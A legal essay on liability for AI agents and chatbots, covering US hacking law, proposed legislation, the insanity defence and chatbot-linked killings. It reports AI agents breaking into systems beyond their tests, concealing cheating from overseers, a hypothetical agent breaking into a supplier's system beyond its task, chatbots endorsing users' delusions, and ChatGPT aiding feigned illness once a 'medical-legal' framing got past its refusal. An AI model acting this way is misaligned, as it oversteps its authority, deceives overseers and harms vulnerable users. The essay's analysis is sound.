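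The paper proposes strict criminal liability for users and these hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and an intent-based offence for anyone who knowingly bypasses an AI's safety limits. The second proposal is easier to defend because the first could convict a courier who had no reason to suspect a crime, although the common-knowledge condition would spare some couriers.

The same problem arises when an AI only encourages a crime. Before Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, he told a companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin. It replied, "I'm impressed." Under English law, a few words of encouragement can make a human an accomplice. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal thought that answering "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to kill his wife could be enough. But an accomplice must also intend to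 encourage the crime, and English law does not treat a chatbot as having any intention.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), shows how much can depend on where legislators place one word. Its most general offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. The main offences over damage divide up the mental element in different ways:

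| Offence | Entering the computer | Causing the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sending harmful code or commands | No entry needed, but the person must knowingly send the code | Intentional |
| Break-in with reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Break-in with damage and loss | Intentional | No mental element |

Every offence in the table requires an intentional act by a person, either breaking in or deliberately causing damage. This includes the last offence, which looks promising for a prosecutor because nobody need have intended any harm. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act in 1986, the Senate committee explained that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective". The Model Penal Code calls this purpose, and it is the most demanding state of mind in the Code.

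*United States v. Morris* (1991) tested how far this reached. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security, and the worm got in by guessing passwords and exploiting software bugs. To avoid overloading machines, Morris made it check whether a computer already had a copy. He worried that administrators would make their computers falsely report one, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed.

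A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The appeal court held that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the damage, partly because an earlier version of the law had repeated the mental element before the words about damage and Congress had dropped the repetition.

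*Morris* is a useful precedent for AI because the worm acted by itself for hours, in ways its author had not predicted, and nobody thought this excused him. A person who sends an AI agent to break into one company's network could likewise be guilty even if the agent does far more damage than planned. Morris misjudged the scale, but he wanted his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas the wholesaler did not want any break-in at all. Under *Morris*, a defendant must have intended the access but need not have intended the damage.

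There may be an exception for someone who finds out while the act is still going on. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a man accidentally drove onto a policeman's foot and then refused to move the car. An English court upheld his conviction for assault because the act was still going on when he decided to leave the car there. If a manager at the wholesaler had seen in the logs on Saturday that the agent was inside the supplier's system and left it running until Monday, a prosecutor could make a similar argument.

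### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

The July intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents brought this gap to Congress's attention. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

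Changing those words adds a human mind, and the prosecutor's problem is that there isn't one. Ohm accepted this in the rest of his evidence. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he saw a place for criminal law but warned that hacking laws could run into the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. In July, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly wrote that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime, but that the question becomes more complex when an agent does it.

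Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on a CFAA charge under the current statute. Johnson reports that, under department policy, prosecutors should show that the defendant knew, at the time of access, why it was not allowed. OpenAI told its models to hack, but only inside a test, and it would argue that it had authorised any access it intended.

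Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". His argument better supports recklessness, because a company that has seen its agents break out knows that it may happen again, not that the next test is practically certain to end in a break-in. Even knowledge would fall short of the "conscious objective" that the Senate committee described in 1986.

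A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is relying on a lower mental standard in a civil case. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law, seeking an order against further unauthorised access but no damages. The law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. The quoted phrase suits AI agents well, but the group still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the claim "completely without merit".

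Ohm recommended strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* adds that Ohm suggested a new right for consumers to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Victims can already sue people who violate the Act, but they must prove the same intent a prosecutor would, so a new right would do little unless Congress also relaxed that requirement.

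### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want Congress to change the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Before the hearing, Hawley described plans that Roll Call summarised as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users.

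A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), gives more detail:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

These are a journalist's summaries in Chinese, and the wording for operators is odd because the law does not treat software as reckless. The bill probably refers to an operator who knowingly runs an agent in reckless disregard of the danger. If so, the wholesaler would not be criminally liable unless somebody there knew what the agent might do.

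The standard for developers is lower, and it would be a much bigger change. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. Developers of leading models routinely test how well the models can hack, so a prosecutor would have little trouble proving that they knew of the ability. The case would then depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much like an ordinary negligence claim but with prison as a possible result. Murphy has said that executives could face jail. Federal criminal law rarely punishes mere negligence, but the Clean Water Act, for example, lets courts imprison people for negligent pollution.

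An offence requiring purpose will almost never reach a developer, because no sensible company wants its agents to attack strangers. The bill's supporters could make this point in reply, but a recklessness standard would meet much of the concern. It would cover managers who had read the warnings and carried on, but not an engineer who made an honest mistake about which safeguards would work.

Reports disagree about whether the senators have introduced the bill. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". LaCasse wrote that the senators had announced plans to introduce the bill, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had already introduced it. The bill is not law, and its new offences could not apply to the July intrusion because the US Constitution bans retroactive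 criminal laws.

Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that House Democrats signalled plans for investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Bailey's doubts suggest that a lack of effort is not the main obstacle to enforcing the CFAA.

### Drivers who trusted the car

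Prosecutors have had more success with people who were supposed to be watching a machine. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the car's safety driver. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it.

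The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was in control. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

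Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot in December 2019 when his Model S left a Los Angeles freeway, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence and did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in June 2023.

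Neither case produced a trial verdict, so no jury had to decide how far a driver may rely on automation. Both sentences were light for such deaths, and the judges may have felt that the drivers were not the only ones at fault. In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. Her idea fits Vasquez well because Uber had designed both the system and her job, but it fits Riad less well because he chose to rely on Autopilot on an ordinary journey.

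The driving cases do not apply easily to the olive oil example. Both drivers had a legal duty to watch the road, but nobody had given the employee a similar duty to watch the agent. Both cases also involved deaths, and negligence is commonly enough for criminal liability when someone dies. It is usually not enough when a person's carelessness leads software to change a price list.

Legislators can move responsibility. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the relevant parts are in force, the person in the driving seat of an approved self-driving car will not be guilty of dangerous driving for what the car does while driving itself. A company will have to answer to regulators for how the car behaves.

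### Could the machine have the guilty mind?

If no human has the necessary state of mind, perhaps the AI does. The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which offers three models:

1. **Perpetration through another.** The AI is an innocent agent, and the programmer or user who deliberately employed it is guilty.
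2. **Natural and probable consequence.** Nobody wanted the crime, but the programmer or user should have foreseen it as a natural result of what the AI was doing. They are guilty if the offence accepts negligence. If they had planned a different crime, they answer for the extra one too.
3. **Direct liability.** The AI is guilty itself because it performed the act and had the required mental element.

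Hallevy's first two models mostly restate existing law. The second might cover the developer if hacking were a crime of negligence, but the CFAA requires intent, so the model would not help a prosecutor there.

The third model depends on a minimal definition of a mind. For Hallevy, knowledge means taking in information through sensors and processing it, and specific intent means having an aim. He argues that an AI can do both, and that criminal law does not require feelings or a moral sense. He would even allow defences such as insanity for machines. But on this definition, a security camera that recognises faces has knowledge, and a chess program intends to win. If such systems meet the standard, meeting it does not show that an AI deserves blame.

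In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020), Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor examine a system's internal workings to see whether it has something like beliefs about the world, goals, and commitments to plans for reaching them. A system built that way could have an intention in a functional sense. They treat the mental capacities needed for responsibility as a separate requirement, so an AI could intend an act without being responsible for it.

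One example is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot made by Swiss artists in 2014. It spent up to $100 in bitcoin a week on items chosen at random from an illegal online market, including ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. Police seized the bot and its purchases in January 2015. The prosecutor later returned everything except the ecstasy and charged nobody. The bot is a poor candidate for a guilty mind because it chose at random. The artists are better candidates because they knew it might buy drugs and welcomed the result.

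Modern agents look much more like Lagioia and Sartor's functional intenders. According to Liu, Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate subcommittee that the OpenAI agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. It would be hard to describe that behavior without words such as "plan" and "conceal". I think a court could reasonably find intention in that functional sense, if the law ever required it to decide the question. It would still be unclear what a conviction would achieve.

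### Something that can be punished

Courts punish people to give them what they deserve, to deter them and others, to stop them from offending again, or to reform them. Hallevy thinks most penalties have a machine equivalent. A judge could order that an AI be deleted instead of executed, or switched off for a period instead of imprisoned.

These orders might make people safer, but they would not clearly be punishment. Developers can already retrain or withdraw a model without a trial, and a regulator could order them to. Only someone who can be blamed can deserve punishment, and few lawyers think that present AI systems can be blamed. Deterrence works only on something that changes its behaviour to avoid a penalty. In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Sartor argue that an AI which weighs costs and benefits could be deterred in this way. However, it would respond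 to the threat only if its developer had trained it to take legal penalties into account, and the developer could instead train it to avoid the crime directly.

It is also unclear what the court would punish. The purchasing agent is one running copy of a model that thousands of other businesses use. Deleting that copy would not change the others, and a new copy would behave the same way. Deleting the whole model would mostly hurt its developer and customers, including the many who had done nothing wrong.

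English law once similarly treated animals and objects as at fault for deaths. Under the rule of deodand, a thing that killed a person, such as a cart or a horse, was forfeit, though its owner usually paid its value instead. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, after inquest juries had begun to make railway companies pay large sums for engines that had killed people.

Supporters of AI punishment point out that courts regularly convict companies, which have no body or conscience either. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch develop this comparison in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They think that punishing an AI could be coherent, because the law might attribute a guilty mind to it much as it does to a company, and that a court might publicly acknowledge the wrong done to victims by convicting it. But an AI has no money to lose, whereas a company can pay a fine from its own money,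 and the loss gives its shareholders and managers a reason to change how it behaves.

Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI itself as a policy. They worry that it would be costly and that treating AI as an offender might lead to legal rights for it. They would rather create new crimes for people who develop or use AI carelessly, name a responsible person for each system where necessary, and expand civil liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also finds punishing the AI unsatisfying, for practical reasons.

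In *Operational Agency* (2026), Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang propose letting courts treat an AI's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The AI's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A court would then map how developers, deployers and users shaped the system and divide the blame among them. The AI itself would not be convicted or become a legal person.

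In the olive oil case, the agent's records might show that it looked for ways round the supplier's normal prices, that it expected the change to work, and that no safeguard made it stop and ask. The missing safeguard is good evidence against people. For example, if the developer had removed a safeguard that stopped agents from using passwords they find, that would help to prove recklessness, provided somebody there understood the danger. The agent's goals are much weaker evidence against people, because the agent was trying to get a lower price by breaking in, and the employee had asked only for a lower price.

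The proposal therefore works better for recklessness and negligence than for crimes of intent. Mukherjee and Chang's five examples, which include a self-driving car crash, a biased hiring tool and a price-fixing cartel, come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, where liability often does not depend on a guilty mind. If a judge in a hacking prosecution under the CFAA accepted the agent's goal in place of the wholesaler's intent, the prosecution would no longer have to prove that intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

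## Insanity pleas, and whether the idea fits machines

The insanity defence is a plea that a mental disorder left the defendant not criminally responsible for an act, even if the act was intentional. It matters for AI because some people have killed while suffering delusions that a chatbot seems to have encouraged. Gabriel Hallevy has also raised the possibility that a malfunctioning AI could itself plead insanity.

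### The M'Naghten test and the Model Penal Code test

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the Tory party was persecuting him, shot and killed Edward Drummond, the private secretary of the prime minister, Robert Peel. He had probably mistaken Drummond for Peel. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges what the law was. Their answer is still the test for insanity in England and, with variations, in many American states.

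The law presumes that defendants are sane. To rebut this, a defendant has to show that a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" meant they did not know the "nature and quality" of the act or did not know that it was wrong. A man who strangles his wife in the belief that he is squeezing a lemon does not know the nature of his act. A woman who drowns her child because she thinks God has commanded it knows what she is doing, but may not know that it is wrong.

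In England, "wrong" in the insanity test means against the law. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man who had given his wife a fatal dose of aspirin told the police, "I suppose they will hang me for this." His plea failed because he knew he had committed a crime. Many American courts ask whether the defendant knew that the act was morally wrong, which makes the defence easier to establish for someone who believed God had commanded the act.

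The judges also said that if a defendant's only symptom is a delusion, the court should imagine that the delusion is true and ask whether the act would then have been lawful. A man who kills someone he imagines is about to kill him has an excuse, but a man who kills to avenge an imagined insult does not. The obvious criticism is that this rule requires people to reason sensibly inside their delusions.

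The Model Penal Code has a wider test. Defendants are not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, they lack "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that their conduct is criminal or to conform to the law. (States could choose "wrongful" instead of "criminal".) The loss of understanding need not be total, and the test also covers people who know an act is wrong but cannot stop themselves. The test became less popular after a Washington jury in 1982 acquitted John Hinckley of shooting President Reagan. In 1984 Congress passed a narrower federal test that leaves out self-control and requires the defendant to prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence.

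Few defendants use the plea under either test. Lisa Callahan and colleagues found in a 1991 study of eight US states that defendants pleaded insanity in fewer than 1% of felony cases, and about a quarter of those pleas succeeded.

### Why insanity differs from having no guilty mind

The wholesaler's employee in the olive oil case is sane, but she has no guilty mind because she did not know that the agent would break into anything. The insanity defence can excuse a defendant even if they had the intention that the crime requires.

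The US Supreme Court dealt with this difference in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020). James Kahler had shot dead his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two teenage daughters in 2009. Kansas had abolished the traditional insanity defence. Defendants there could use mental illness to show that they lacked the required intent, and could raise it at sentencing, but they could not be excused because illness had stopped them from recognising that their act was wrong. Kahler, who had been sentenced to death, argued that the Constitution required Kansas to allow that excuse.

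He lost by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that lawyers and doctors had disagreed about insanity for centuries, and that each state could make its own choice. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent compared two defendants. One shoots a person because mental illness makes him think the victim is a dog. The other knows that the victim is a person but thinks a dog has ordered him to shoot. Kansas would acquit the first, because he never intended to kill a human being, and convict the second, whereas the traditional defence would excuse both.

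Most of the chatbot cases that worry people resemble Breyer's second defendant, with the chatbot in place of the dog. Someone who kills because he thinks his chatbot has revealed a plot against him usually knows that he is killing a person. He therefore has the guilty mind required for murder, and in Kansas he would probably be guilty of it. Idaho, Montana and Utah have similar laws.

### What happens after a successful plea

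A defendant acquitted for lack of a guilty mind normally goes free, while one who succeeds with an insanity plea normally goes to a psychiatric hospital with no fixed release date. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), a man had tried to steal a jacket, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. The Supreme Court held that the state could keep him in hospital for longer, because the purpose was treatment and public safety, which made the length of a prison sentence irrelevant. Hinckley spent more than 30 years in hospital, and a judge ended the last restrictions on him only in 2022. English judges have more choice and can order hospital treatment, supervision in the community or outright discharge.

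The consequences are much the same in Canada. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026) cites a comparison in which Canadians found not criminally responsible were more likely to be in detention than convicted offenders, and remained under supervision for longer. A guilty person therefore has little reason to fake insanity over a minor crime, but has more reason to do so when facing a life sentence for murder.

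Some seriously mentally ill defendants do not plead insanity. Jaswant Singh Chail, whose Replika companion had praised his plan to attack the Queen, pleaded guilty. In 2023 the judge accepted that he had been psychotic, but gave him a nine-year sentence that began in a secure hospital.

### Samuel Whittemore

On 19 February 2025 Samuel Whittemore, 34, killed his wife, Margaux, and badly injured his mother, Dorothy, at his parents' home in Readfield, Maine. According to Maine State Police's *Arrest Made and Victims Identified in Readfield Homicide* (2025), a trooper caught him near the house. He was running naked down the road. He screamed and made incomprehensible remarks, but also told the police that he had killed the people he loved most and that he was sorry.

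Before the plea could be heard, he had to be fit for trial, which is a separate question about his state of mind during the proceedings. An evaluation that spring found him unfit, according to the Kennebec Journal (2025), and the court committed him to state custody for treatment. By October he could take part in his own defence.

He then pleaded that he was not criminally responsible. The main evidence at the hearing, which the Kennebec Journal also covered, came from Melissa Jankowski, a forensic psychologist with Maine's State Forensic Service. She testified that he had bipolar 1 disorder with psychotic features and was in a manic episode with delusions at the time of the attack. No doctor had diagnosed him with a mental disorder before. April O'Grady, a psychiatrist for the defence, said he had believed that robots were taking over the earth and that his wife had become part machine.

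Jankowski, a psychologist, said Whittemore had told her that he was using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day before the attack. He talked to it as a companion, and it told him that he was smart, special and doing OK. In her view, stress at work and his focus on AI appeared to have contributed to his instability. The 14-hour figure is his own account, and press reports of the hearing do not mention chat logs that would confirm it.

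Justice Michaela Murphy ruled on 16 October 2025 that Whittemore was not criminally responsible. Margaux's relatives, some of whom had travelled from France, asked for prison, but the judge committed him over their objections (Bangor Daily News, 2025). He will stay in one of Maine's two state psychiatric hospitals until his treatment team and a judge agree that he is not a danger to anyone.

Maine uses only the first half of the Model Penal Code test, so the issue was whether Whittemore could appreciate that the attack was wrong. The experts testified that he could not. His apology to the police does not contradict this, because the test concerns the moment of the act. The result might have been different under Kansas law, because he seemed to know soon afterwards that he had killed his wife. His lawyers could have argued, though, that someone who thinks his wife is a machine does not intend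 to kill a human being.

The ruling does not show that ChatGPT caused the killing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* (2026) notes that reporting links the chatbot to Whittemore's deteriorating mental state but does not establish that it gave him any violent instruction. ChatGPT also played little part in the legal test. If he had spent those 14 hours a day reading science fiction, the same diagnosis and the same inability to see that the act was wrong should have led to the same ruling.

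### Can a chatbot cause insanity in law?

Both insanity tests require a disorder, whatever its cause. A person who does something terrible because a chatbot has convinced them of a falsehood is not legally insane for that reason. Ronny Zamora, a Florida teenager who had killed an elderly neighbour, made a similar argument at his trial in 1977. His lawyer blamed "television intoxication" from thousands of hours of violent programmes. The judge excluded testimony from an expert on the general effects of television violence, and the jury convicted Zamora of murder.

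Experts often disagree about whether a defendant has a qualifying disorder, whether or not a chatbot was involved. Jason Eaton went on trial in 2026, charged with shooting three students in Vermont in 2023. A psychiatrist called by the prosecution accepted that he had struggled with his mental health but testified that he had no psychotic disorder and so did not meet the legal standard for insanity (Elder-Connors, 2026, *Expert witness for prosecution testifies Jason Eaton wasn't insane*). Eaton's lawyers attacked her methods.

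Psychiatrists do not yet know how often chatbots bring on psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes the possibility that some patients would have become ill anyway, but a chatbot made them ill sooner or more severely. The article discusses a woman who had no history of psychosis but had been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. Her chat logs showed the chatbot echoing her delusions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) likewise propose, in an account they call provisional, that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's tendency to agree with people and make things up. Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal in a claim against the developer, but not for an insanity plea, so long as the illness is real.

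A delusion about AI is also not a separate legal category. Hudon and Pagé studied all 29 published Quebec decisions up to the end of 2025 that involved psychosis with AI-related delusions, such as a belief that an AI was controlling the person's actions. They did not examine whether chatbots had caused the delusions. Judges recorded violence towards others in 12 of the 15 cases where AI was central to the delusion and in 8 of the other 14. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. The record linked the violence directly to beliefs about AI in 9 of the 15 cases, compared with 2 of the 14. This second result is less informative than it looks, because one reason for classing AI as "central" was that the person used it to justify their behaviour.

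A prosecutor might compare a chatbot to a drug. Defendants generally cannot rely on a psychotic state they brought on by getting drunk or high. In *R v Coley* (2013), a 17-year-old attacked a neighbour with a knife after smoking strong cannabis, possibly during a brief psychotic episode, and the Court of Appeal treated this as voluntary intoxication. If heavy chatbot use counted as intoxication, someone like Whittemore could lose the insanity defence.

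The comparison with intoxication fails on the wording of the rules, because a conversation is not a substance. The Model Penal Code defines intoxication as a disturbance resulting from "the introduction of substances into the body", and Maine's statute refers to "alcohol, drugs or similar substances". The timing also differs. Harris, another appellant in the *Coley* judgment, had been drinking heavily, stopped, and set fire to his own house days later during a psychosis that the drinking had caused. The court quashed his conviction because he was ill at the time and no longer drunk. A person who becomes psychotic over months of talking to a chatbot resembles Harris more than Coley.

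Drug use complicates insanity pleas involving chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a drug-induced manic episode. He was a patient, not a defendant, but if he had attacked someone, the court would have paid far more attention to the drugs than to the chatbot.

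In the English case *R v Quick* (1973), the Court of Appeal distinguished a disease of the mind from a malfunction caused by an external factor, such as a blow to the head, a drug or "hypnotic influences". An external factor can lead to a complete acquittal, with no hospital order, if the person had no control over their body. A defence lawyer might argue that a persuasive chatbot is a hypnotic influence, but this would probably fail because people who kill under a delusion usually control their movements.

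### ChatGPT as a coach for faking

Chatbots might also help sane defendants fake insanity. Psychiatrists call faking an illness for gain "malingering". *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025), in the journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, tested how much ChatGPT 3.5 could help.

In February 2024 the researchers wrote 15 questions about psychosis, malingering and the insanity defence, and asked the model each one five times in fresh conversations. Three forensic psychiatrists each scored all 75 answers. Of the 225 scores, 80% were accurate, 14% partially accurate and 6% inaccurate. Thirteen answers were marked inaccurate, each by only one psychiatrist. The model did well on details that distinguish real hallucinations from faked ones. For example, it correctly said that real hallucinations usually come and go, and that people who hear commands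 do not feel bound to obey all of them.

The researchers then gave the model eight harder tasks, including acting as a patient with schizophrenia in a psychiatric interview. It could imitate single symptoms but could not combine them convincingly. Its patient explained his confusion in elegant metaphors, saying that words tripped over each other "like dancers with too many partners". A person with a severe thought disorder would be unlikely to describe it so neatly. The model refused to write a script to help a defendant fake illness, but it complied when asked for a conversation showing symptoms of schizophrenia in a "medical-legal" evaluation.

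These results show that the information was available and mostly right, but not that anyone could use it to fool an examiner, because nobody in the study tried to feign illness and no psychiatrist had to detect it. The paper also concludes that ChatGPT is a better coach than an ordinary internet search, but it did not test a search engine. The researchers are psychiatrists who knew what to ask, and a frightened defendant might do worse. But ChatGPT 3.5 was weak even by the standards of the day, and the models of late 2026 should be much better at playing a consistent patient over a long conversation.

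Beyond the interview, an examiner has evidence such as video of the crime, witnesses who saw the defendant beforehand, and chat logs. Months of deluded messages from before the crime are hard to fake after an arrest, but a message asking how to seem schizophrenic would ruin the plea. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and get away with it. If that is true, her wish to escape detection would be good evidence that she knew killing him was wrong.

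### The killing of Suzanne Adams

A killer's insanity can make it easier to hold someone else liable. On 5 August 2025 police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. Soelberg had beaten and strangled his mother, then killed himself. For months he had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby. It had agreed that a vodka bottle's packaging suggested an assassination attempt, told him that his risk of delusion was "near zero", and accepted his theory that his mother was trying to poison him through his car's air vents.

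First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The bank alleges that the chatbot intensified those delusions, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). It accuses Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, of approving the model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Its claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

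Soelberg's own act may not break the chain of causation between ChatGPT and his mother's death. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, only a free, deliberate and informed act breaks it, and a man who kills his mother because he falsely believes she is trying to kill him is not well informed. If he was insane, his choice was arguably not free either. The estate would therefore want to show that he was very ill, while OpenAI might prefer to show that he knew what he was doing. No criminal court will decide this, because he is dead, so a civil jury may have to assess his sanity.

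Proof that Soelberg was insane would stop OpenAI from pointing to the killing as an independent act, but the estate must still show that Adams would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. Soelberg's illness could hurt the estate on that point. Police reports of drinking and suicide threats went back to 2018, and OpenAI could argue that he was dangerous long before he used a chatbot. The estate can answer that his general condition did not make his mother the target and that ChatGPT endorsed specific accusations against her, which is a better argument than a general complaint that chatbots are bad for unstable people.

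The other difficulty is foreseeability. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when a user repeatedly names the person he fears. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI is not a therapist, and Soelberg does not appear to have announced a plan to kill. But the estate's case does not depend on a duty to report him, because it also objects to how ChatGPT answered him. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that such negligence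 claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

Soelberg's estate has brought its own suit in federal court over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT "foreseeably reinforced" his delusions, in the words of Law360's *ChatGPT Reinforced Delusions, Led To Murder-Suicide, Man’s Estate Says* (2026). OpenAI asked the judge to halt that case while the state court dealt with Adams's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a model might encourage violence towards others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known about only one of those risks. The ruling was procedural, but it suggests that a win for one estate would not guarantee a win for the other.

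The rule against profiting from one's own crime can also bar a claim by the killer or the killer's estate. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman who had stabbed her mother to death while psychotic sued the health trust that had failed to treat her properly. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because her manslaughter conviction meant that she bore some responsibility. No court has convicted Soelberg of the killing, so his estate could argue that he bore none.

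Adams's case is now one of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which one judge manages together. In July 2026, claimants' lawyers expected the number of suits over ChatGPT to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

### Why an insane person may still have to pay

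The bank could also have a claim against Soelberg's estate, since insanity is generally no defence to a civil claim in the United States. In *McGuire v. Almy* (1937) a nurse sued a mentally ill woman who had hit her with the leg of a piece of furniture. The Massachusetts court held that the woman was liable, despite her illness, if she was capable of intending the blow and did intend it.

The rule covers carelessness too. A driver with schizophrenia has to meet the standard of a reasonable sane driver. Courts usually justify this by saying that when one of two blameless people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it, and that liability encourages relatives to supervise the person who is ill. They also want to discourage defendants from faking illness. Wisconsin recognised a limited exception in *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (1970) for a sudden attack that the driver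 had no reason to expect. The driver in that case thought God had taken hold of her steering wheel, but the jury found her negligent because earlier delusions had given her enough warning to stay off the road.

English law is similar. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with undiagnosed schizophrenia set himself alight with petrol and badly burned his nephew, who was trying to stop him. The Court of Appeal held the man to the ordinary standard of care, so his household insurance could cover the claim, which made it worth bringing.

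The German Civil Code starts from the opposite rule. Under section 827, people are not responsible for damage they cause in a state of mental disturbance that rules out the free exercise of their will. If they temporarily got into that state through alcohol or "similar means", they are liable as if they had been negligent, unless they were not at fault for getting into it. Under section 829, people who are not responsible must still pay as far as fairness requires if the victim cannot recover from someone who had a duty to supervise them, but they can keep enough to live on.

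Suppose a wealthy German user, convinced by a psychosis that his neighbour is a spy, breaks the neighbour's arm and causes €50,000 of losses. Section 827 excuses him, but a court could order him to pay much or all of the €50,000 under section 829, particularly if the neighbour is poor and uninsured. If he has only a modest pension, the neighbour probably gets nothing from him. An American court would hold him liable in both cases, even if he could not pay in full.

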